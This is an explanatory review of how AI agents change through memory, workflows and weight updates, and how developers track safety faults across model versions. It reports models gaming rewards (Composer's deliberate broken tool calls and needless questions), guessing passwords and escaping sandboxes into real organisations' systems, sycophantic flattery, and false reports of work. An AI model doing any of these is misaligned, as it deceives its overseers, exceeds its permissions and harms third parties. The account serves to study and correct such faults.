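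In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a new request with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. On average, seven leading models of 2025 behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases with the history and in none without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst and OpenAI's GPT-5 best. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so these figures measure how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often one forms.

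The researchers did watch one form develop, in which an agent links refunds with happy customers, in a simulation of 100 customer-service chats. The agent's behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and saved the episode. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The test was small, with ten questions every ten rounds, but it shows why past good behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent will behave while it is still adding to its memory.

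The coding experiment does not show whether the strategies caused the change or whether any extra text would have done the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models gather experience from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful instructions. Across three safety tests, the share of harmful instructions that agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On the main browser test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

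To check whether length alone explained the effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with padding of the same length in the agent's standing instructions. In this run, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser instructions originally, 38% with the padding and 51% with the experience. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. Retrieving more memories at a time made the effect worse, although each memory was harmless by itself.

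Zhao and colleagues suggest that experience from successful tasks makes the model more likely to act because it fills the context with steps such as "open the cupboard, then place the object inside" and hardly ever includes an example of stopping. They read through the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. In others, including 39% of the cases for Claude in the household test, the memory had mainly fixed formatting errors that had kept the agent from finishing. So part of the increase in unsafe responses came from the agent getting better at completing tasks, rather than from a loss of caution.

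The researchers also had agents learn from 50 harmful tasks, to test whether adding refusals to a memory that lacked them would help. Memories of refusing these tasks kept unsafe behaviour down, but agents succeeded noticeably less often on ordinary tasks, probably because they now refused too much. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made safety even worse. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, the agents did not recover by themselves.

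The two studies found effects in the same direction but of quite different sizes. The 45-point fall in refusals comes from one model, one kind of memory and one test. Zhao and colleagues found smaller changes in broader, better-controlled tests, and these are probably closer to what an operator should expect. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may resist better, but the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the model being weak.

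### Tools, workflows and self-training

Shao and colleagues tested how agents make and reuse tools with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool. The second was a similar task in which a security flaw would matter. On average, agents built on eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool itself had a flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a check that the new situation required. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer records. The tool worked properly for that purpose, but when the agent later used it on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify the patients.

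Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. No model refused more than 7.3% of the 371 samples.

A workflow can change a model's behaviour without adding any knowledge. Shao and colleagues used a program that searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the program had arrived at a workflow in which the model writes three answers and then picks one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The picking step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and when a request is harmful, the most detailed answer is often the most dangerous. An engineer reading a description of this workflow would probably see nothing wrong with it.

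The fourth kind of change was to the weights, through self-training, in which a model learns from problems it generates or selects. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after self-training with this or a similar method, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful. In the two models they followed through 200 training steps, safety declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly as in the refund experiment. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own recent failures, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites after self-training.

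Simple remedies partly reduced all of these problems. For memory, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the picking step. For self-training, they followed it with a short round of safety training.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
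|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory in the 40 written cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights of one small model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The sentence about memories recovered 12.5 of the 45 points the coding agent had lost. A warning to assess outside projects for safety worked much better. It raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%, though that still lets through almost a third of the malicious code. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend, but did not test, an automatic scan before storage and a second check whenever an agent reuses the tool in a new setting.

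### How far people can control a text memory

The safety case for text memory is that people can see what the agent has learned. Gallego chose plain files with descriptive names partly so that a person could inspect and edit them. After a mixed sequence of 12 writing tasks, the agent had eight such files, which anyone could read in a few minutes. Its final scores averaged 0.78, against 0.52 for an agent without memory or feedback, so readable notes can also be useful. An operator can also remove a note much more easily than a pattern in the weights, record each note's source and date, and keep old versions.

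These advantages help when a wrong lesson looks wrong. A supervisor who finds "offer a refund to improve the rating" can delete it, and a filter might catch it first. The advantages help much less against the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, because every entry in those memories was harmless and a reviewer reading them one at a time would have approved them all. An operator can detect this kind of harm only by testing the agent with its memory loaded, which becomes harder as the memory grows. A busy agent could also write thousands of files instead of eight, and hardly anyone would read them.

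If an agent applies its lessons too widely, the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest storing each lesson with the kind of task it came from and using it only for that kind of task. This can be a problem for safety rules. A rule about protecting addresses that was learned in parcel chats should also apply in billing chats, but the agent wouldn't use it there until someone extended it. Operators may do better to let agents write only narrow lessons and to put broad prohibitions in the system prompt or the tools.

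In the bank experiment, one model's notes worked for another without any retraining, so an operator could spread a correction, good or bad, to a whole fleet of agents within minutes. Tablan and colleagues designed Spark to make each entry available to every agent connected to the same store, across users and models, and no person reviewed the entries in their experiment. They measured only whether borrowed notes help with banking tasks, not whether they weaken refusals. They cite earlier work in which a model performed worse with borrowed memory than with none. Outsiders may also tamper with a memory, so operators need to control who can write to it.

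Reliable deletion depends on records of what each stored item has influenced. Chen and colleagues point out that blocking one bad action does not show that its cause has gone, since the same influence can return from a summary, a skill or another agent's copy. For the leaked address, the phone company would need to keep the original incident on file and link it to every rule, summary and tool that came out of it. If the account-number rule later turned out to be wrong, staff could follow those links and correct each item. Without the links, they would have to search the whole memory for sentences that looked related, and they might miss a tool that had the old rule only in its code.

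## Changing the weights while the system is in use

A change to the weights can affect any reply, whereas a stored note helps only when a program loads it. Most developers make such changes before they release a model. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, also makes them while customers are working. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' reactions and ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

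Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. These can imitate a computer quite well but are much worse at imitating the person giving the instructions. Training on real sessions avoids that problem.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how customers respond, and Cursor turns these records into rewards. An edit that stays in the code presumably raises the reward, and an annoyed follow-up message lowers it. Training then adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data comes from the same version of the model it is training. With data from an earlier version, training is more likely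 to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of customers. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response was 10.3% shorter. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much difference a customer would notice. A security hole in code that the customer kept would not show up in any of these measures.

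### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, and some of these are invalid. Cursor originally left the invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to write an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes real attempts less likely and never discourages broken calls, so broken calls become more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so they earn −1, which is less than the average for an attempt with any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company discovered the problem.

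Composer's other trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking left no code to penalise. This trick was harder to recognise because asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward function discouraged asking, and without a correction the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

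In both cases, training put the trick into the weights, and the developer worked out the fix. In the rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), training kept adjusting the model in θ to suit the feedback r, as designed, until engineers changed how the system calculated r. If another team trained a model with the old reward, it could learn the same trick. While Cursor was discarding invalid tool calls, customer complaints about them would have had no effect on the weights.

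Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulator, where a cheat gets a higher score. Real customers object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for faults that customers can see. But if the phone company trained its support agent on ratings, the agent might learn to give out addresses without checking account numbers. Skipping the check would please nearly everyone except the person whose address was given out, who isn't in the chat to give a rating.

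### Who receives the new weights

Cursor pools what it learns from all its customers into one set of weights. Pooling makes weak signals usable and gives the developer a single version to test, but it also lets a bad lesson from some customers' sessions reach everyone.

A developer can instead keep the main weights fixed and train a small adapter for each user or organisation. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though it hasn't said whether they would use adapters. Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that today's models lack familiarity with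 new and changing situations more than they lack intelligence, and that knowledge of those situations belongs in the weights. Engram works on this problem, so it has an interest in the answer.

If each organisation has its own adapter, a bad lesson stays within that organisation, and the developer can delete the adapter without changing anyone else's model. But a developer with 5,000 customers then has 5,000 changing systems to test. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, static base model.

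A model can also have "fast weights", which change during a single task. The linear attention layer in the earlier worked example adds up terms of the form y_i x_iᵀ. A program can store that running sum as a matrix and update it at every token, so that the matrix acts as temporary weights while the trained ones stay fixed. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, treat this update as a learning rule and ask which pairs it should store. A common choice is to pair each token's value with its own key, but they pair it with the previous token's key so that the matrix learns what comes next. If the program clears the matrix after the task, it erases everything the matrix learned, whether good or bad.

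### How new training can erase a refusal

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes catastrophic forgetting as a model getting worse at old tasks as a result of learning new ones. This happens because old and new behaviour depend on the same weights.

Suppose a tiny model calculates the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for each request and answers if the score is above zero. Let x₁ be 1 for any request about a customer record, and let x₂ be 1 only if the record belongs to someone other than the person asking. With weights of 1 and −2, a question about the customer's own parcel scores 1, so the model answers. A request for a stranger's address scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model refuses.

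The phone company now trains the model to be more forthcoming, using only chats about customers' own records and a target score of 3. The model's first error is 1 − 3 = −2. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent raises w₁ from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 on the next step. The other weight doesn't change, because x₂ is 0 in every example. But a request for a stranger's address now scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the model answers it. The company didn't train the model to disclose strangers' addresses, and a test on customers' own records would show only improvement.

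Real models spread each habit over many weights, which makes the damage harder to predict. Refusals are probably more vulnerable to this damage than most habits, because ordinary work contains thousands of examples of helping and very few of refusing. This fits the decline in safety that Shao and colleagues found after self-training.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the request for a stranger's address is added back with its target of −1, training can reach weights of 3 and −4, which meet both targets exactly. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues describe replay as widely used and practical, but object that most methods replay old data after a fixed number of training steps, although the same number of steps can change the weights by very different amounts. Their method bases its replay schedule on the human forgetting curve.

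Replay protects only the behaviors that someone thought to include. A later round of safety training has the same limit, and in Shao and colleagues' test it undid only part of the damage.

### Google's "sleep" method

Another approach is to store new lessons in additional weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, build on Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of learning processes running at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the other layers never change after training. The researchers fill the gap with a chain of blocks, each with its own update interval. Block ℓ has weights θ_ℓ and changes only when the step number is a multiple of its interval C_ℓ:

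θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ η_t ∇L(θ_ℓ; x_t)

The sum covers the inputs x_t since the last update, η_t is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the error. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the faster block changes ten times for each change in the slower one.

Each update to the faster block can overwrite what it has learned. Just before an update, the model therefore stops taking new input and "sleeps":

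1. It calculates the faster block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It sets up a "student", a version of itself with those new weights and a small set of extra weights in the slower block. The model as it was before the update serves as the "teacher". Training adjusts only the extra weights, so that the student behaves like the teacher.
3. It applies the update, clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the faster block, and keeps the new ones in the slower block.

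In the second step, training maximises the average of

(1 − α)r − αD

where r rewards the student for continuing a piece of the teacher's text as the teacher did, D measures how far apart their token probabilities are, and α sets the balance between the two.

A "dreaming" phase follows, without human supervision. The model writes its own practice material, selects the most promising pieces and a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. It receives a reward of 1 for a piece if the copy trained on it does better on the task, and 0 otherwise.

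Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see. They compared their method with SEAL, an earlier system in which a model also writes its own training data.

| Method | Correct after studying one passage | Correct after studying 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
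| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement here came from the practice material, and the lead over SEAL is only two or three points. Consolidation made a clearer difference when a model had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. In-context learning lost most of its gains in this setting. A model with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, while ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting in at least one language.

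These experiments cover facts, languages and reasoning, so they are weak evidence about refusals. Freezing the old weights doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse what it refused before, because its output depends on the old and new weights together. In the tiny model, a new weight of 1.5 on x₁ would have the same effect as raising w₁ from 1 to 2.5. The student's training discourages such changes, but only for the kinds of text that the teacher produces. The student also learns the teacher's unwanted behaviors.

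### Keeping part of the lesson in text

A developer can also reduce how much the weights have to learn. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes Fast-Slow Training, which alternates between improving a model's prompts and training its weights. The paper calls the prompts "fast weights", although they are text. Before each round of six weight updates, the current model attempts some of the upcoming problems. A second language model reads the attempts, including any error messages, and rewrites the prompts. The method keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems, and the model uses all of them during that round.

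The weight updates use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and attempt i receives the value

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for that problem and σ is the standard deviation. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes attempts with positive values more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the weights learn nothing. The prompts can still improve, because the second model can read where each attempt went wrong. On a path-finding puzzle that the original model almost never solved, training the weights alone made hardly any progress for about 250 steps, while the combined method began to improve after about 50.

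An 8-billion-weight Qwen model was trained to predict the output of code and to check facts across several documents. On both tasks, the combined method took a third as many steps to reach the best score achieved by training the weights alone. On maths, a related model needed about 70% as many steps. The methods differed more in how well they preserved the model's ability to keep learning, which researchers call "plasticity". When a model trained on maths by reinforcement learning alone moved on to fact-checking, its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained on maths with the combined method learned fact-checking about as well as one with no maths training.

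The combined method also changed the model less. At the same score, its KL divergence from the original, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ, was up to 70% lower. Tiwari and colleagues treat this as a sign of less forgetting, citing earlier work that found the two were correlated. It is a weak measure of safety because they calculated it on test prompts from the task they were training, which would not show whether the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

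### Noise, privacy and new base models

A customer's reaction is a poor guide to the quality of any single reply. A programmer may delete a good edit because the plan has changed, or keep a bad one without reading it. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see progress. If 80% of edits stayed in the code at first, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring the share to about 81.8%. An A/B test would need roughly 7,500 edits in each group to detect that reliably, and more if many came from the same people. Cursor has that much data, but an organisation that makes 50 edits a day would need most of a year to collect it. This is a serious problem for individual adapters, which have the least data to learn from. Longer tasks also delay feedback. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before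 a customer looks at the result. Jackson and colleagues think this later feedback will be clearer because the customer will be judging a finished piece of work.

Shared updates pose a particular privacy risk. If the phone company fine-tuned its agent on transcripts, the weights could store a customer's address, which would be hard to remove and could appear in someone else's chat. Training on rewards is probably less risky than training the model to copy text, since a success-or-failure reward conveys only about one bit per attempt. But it still reinforces the model's own replies, some of which contain addresses. An adapter keeps the data within one organisation, though it doesn't protect its customers from one another.

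Learning in the weights can also be lost when the developer changes the base model. A LoRA adapter is a correction to one particular weight matrix W, and adding it to a different model's weights would generally produce nonsense. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both use Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Cursor moved to another base model, it could keep its logs, tests and repaired reward function, but it would have to repeat the training on the new model.

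### Can a model with fixed weights keep learning?

HunterJay, who writes on the forum LessWrong, cites several of these obstacles to argue that updating weights during use may be unnecessary. *When Memories Get Good* describes a model that finishes a task, then writes a few short memories and saves detailed documentation. The memories stay in the context, and the model looks up the documentation when it needs it. HunterJay calls this "prosaic continual learning".

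In HunterJay's rough estimate, a context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. With better compression, it could last more than a year. By then the developer will have released a more capable model, which can read the old memories and condense them further. Developers could also train models to write better notes by giving the notes to a fresh copy and scoring that copy on similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for length. HunterJay hasn't tested this, and accepts that the model itself becomes more intelligent only with the next release.

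Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of proposal solves the wrong problem. Notes keep track of information, but Byrnes is interested in how a learner builds new concepts on top of other new concepts, as a person does over 20 years in a profession. In one thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not extend the subject, however long it reasoned in writing. It would have to understand matrices before it could understand eigenvectors, and it has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain before it produces the next token. Because its weights haven't changed, it must do this again for every token.

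Critics replied that written reasoning lets a model overcome the limit. The model can work out an idea, write an explanation suited to its own use, and build on that explanation in its next step. Training could make it better at writing such explanations. Byrnes answered that these would be just another textbook, which the model would still have to make sense of from scratch. Some critics also doubted that an AI needs to learn so deeply during use to automate AI research, since training already covers the relevant fields. Byrnes expects someone to invent a continual learning method that updates the weights, and he does not claim that language models can never become superintelligent.

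Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent should learn from what happens after it acts. He wants agents to learn this way for as long as they operate, without a separate training phase. Composer partly does this because it learns from the consequences of its edits, but people at Cursor decide which consequences count. Sutton's own research also shows that updating the weights is not enough to keep a system learning. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that networks trained with standard methods gradually lose their ability to learn over a long series of tasks. Tiwari and colleagues' maths-trained model failed in a similar way.

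Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. That August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models as "largely static" after deployment. Although the paper was making a case for its own remedy, Cursor's five-hour cycle does seem unusual.

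Tiwari and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on how much text can do without changes to the weights. On the fact-checking task, the system scored 10.6% with improved prompts alone, 11.6% with trained weights alone, and 21.2% with both. On maths, almost all of the improvement came from the weights, perhaps because that model was worse at following instructions. So HunterJay's approach may perform a good deal worse than it could, even on familiar kinds of work. The experiment doesn't settle Byrnes's question, because none of the tasks required learning a new field. The phone company's problem doesn't require that either, since its agent already understands what an account number is.

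## How developers learn from one model version to the next

Cursor's engineers changed how the company calculates rewards, which stopped Composer's trick of writing broken tool calls. Cursor can train later models with the new calculation, so the calculation can outlast every checkpoint that had the trick. Developers correct many safety faults the same way, by changing the material and methods they use for the next version.

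*How we teach AI models* (Robinson, 2026) outlines the usual routine. A developer writes a description of how the model should behave, which companies call a specification or a constitution. The developer then shows the model examples of that behaviour, rewards it for doing well in simulated tasks, and measures progress with tests kept out of training. Engineers and researchers also spend a lot of time talking to the model before they finish it, and note its quirks. The developer penalises those quirks in further training and runs an A/B test to see whether users prefer the result.

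### Following one fault through the cycle

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one fault in enough detail to follow it through most of the cycle. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model and its tests. Anthropic offers the same model as Mythos to vetted organisations and, with extra safeguards, as Fable to everyone else.

Part of the training took place on simulated desktop computers, where the model had to complete tasks by clicking and typing. Some tasks opened at a login screen, but the instructions included no password. Early in the run, staff reading transcripts noticed that these tasks rewarded breaking in. A model could guess common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123", log in and continue. In more extreme cases, models issued themselves new access keys.

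To find out whether the habit was limited to the faulty tasks, staff then built a test from simulated computers that had not shown the problem in training, again with a login screen and no password. Every Claude model they tried, including Mythos 5.1, searched for credentials in every attempt. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also used more drastic hacks.

To trace the cause, Anthropic audited every computer-use environment in its training material. About half of them rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic had checked new environments before using them, but with older and weaker models that couldn't find some of the hacks. It had also never rechecked the old environments after improving its checks.

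Anthropic removed the affected environments until it could repair them and added new ones that discourage hacking. It also gave the models that check environments much more computing time, which lets a weaker model find more of the hacks that a stronger one would use later. These changes apply to future training runs, so Mythos 5.1 still had the hacking habit in its weights when Anthropic released it in September 2026.

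The maker of the phone company's model could treat the leaked address the same way. Staff would first reproduce the leak with invented customers who have similar names. They would then have to find out whether the model ignores account numbers or the look-up tool returns too many records. If the model is the cause, they can write a test in which the right response is to ask for the account number, and add other examples of the same situation to the training data. The next version has to pass the new test without getting worse on the old ones.

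### Faults that outsiders find

Developers can learn from a fault only if somebody notices it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how this news led the company to search its own test records. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

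That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the batch in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that it contained a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious. The tests were partly at fault, because their instructions described a simulation without internet access while a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet.

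The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate problem in August after setting Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it had used an automated assessment to rate the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of the older Opus 4.8. Both findings can be right, because the automated assessment averages over thousands of invented scenarios, and that average is a poor guide to one unusual situation.

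In the September system card, Anthropic conceded that outside evaluators had caught the recent incidents and its own tests had missed them. It added measures to its automated audit for whether a model escapes its sandbox, an isolated computer it should not be able to leave. It also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

### What passes from one generation to the next

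A developer can keep all these lessons without keeping the old model's weights. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, by running new post-training on a pre-trained base model. Such an update reuses the base weights but doesn't need the weights from the previous post-training. If the developer also trains a new base model, it can discard all the old weights.

Developers carry over training tasks, examples, tests, written rules and training methods from one model version to the next. Anthropic's automated audit, for example, draws on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Some involve continuing a real session in which an earlier model behaved recklessly, so the old model's mistake is used to test the new one. Other knowledge is harder to write down. OpenAI relies partly on experienced staff who talk to each new model and judge whether it "feels"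 right, and a company could lose some of that ability when they leave.

Developers also use the outputs of older models to train and test new ones. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on data generated by other models. Claude Opus 4.8 screened Mythos 5.1's training for cheating, and Mythos 5 probed the new model's behaviour in the automated audit and scored the results.

Faults can pass down by the same routes. One model after another could have learned password-guessing from the old login tasks, even if no two of them had shared any weights. Text that an older model wrote can carry that model's habits, and a biased grader can reward them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, an effect the company had not seen in a new model since Opus 4.7. That is a reason for caution if the company uses Mythos 5.1 to judge its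 successors.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was markedly more sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the failure, says that the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recalled asking for feedback on an outline and being told that it was "absolutely pivotal".

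OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into an update. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's replies on criteria such as whether they were correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

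Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company has not published the numbers, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Let P be a reply's score on the main signal, U its score on signals that favour agreeable replies, and w the weight on U. The total reward is

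R = (1 − w)P + wU

Suppose an honest reply has P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while a flattering one has P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. If one change to training sets w to 0.2, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change with the same effect would give the same result on its own. But if the developer combines the two changes and w reaches 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

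Before the launch, OpenAI's results on fixed sets of questions, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to check.

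The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It chose to launch because the users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". The trial was a weak check for this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Training had also just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings.

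In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) considered the company's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its testers. That is fair, but the testers had not named the problem, and if OpenAI blocked every update that felt slightly off to someone, it would also block many good ones. It would be better to delay the launch until somebody had found the cause of the feeling and built a test for it.

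The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous model version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. According to Goldman, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the correction. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the later one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the texts are genuine, the earlier instruction may have added to a problem that OpenAI attributes mainly to training.

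Because the rollback also discarded whatever the update had improved, the lasting correction had to come from changes to OpenAI's own process. In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to having focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. In the longer account, it said it would:

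- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has kept some of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025 reported a sycophancy test on which the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. That same month, OpenAI also let users choose from preset personalities. The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is probably the most important, but outsiders can hardly check it because companies seldom announce versions they decide not to release.

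A model may also score better and still have the fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training against sycophancy might only teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

### Do later versions correct earlier faults?

Some of the improvements are large. Anthropic runs a test in which it weakens the sandbox and records how often a model uses credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released that November, in 3.1%. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%, so the improvement was not limited to one version.

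The comparison uses the same test for both models, so it is good evidence that behaviour in the test changed. It doesn't identify the cause, since Anthropic changed a great deal between the two models, and it doesn't show whether behaviour also improved outside the test. In the automated audit, Mythos 5.1, which came between them, already tried to reach resources outside its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did.

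Anthropic published several other comparisons with Mythos 5.1. The last row of the table is for a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. That test used the Fable versions, with their safeguards.

| Measure | Earlier Claude models | Version 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes on coding tasks in which cheating earned a reward | 0.12–0.44% | About 0.06% |
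| Training episodes with a false report of its own work, on shared tasks | 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.16–0.30% for more recent models | 0.18% |
| Misuse of credentials, on a fixed set of older tasks | Below 0.01% | None found |
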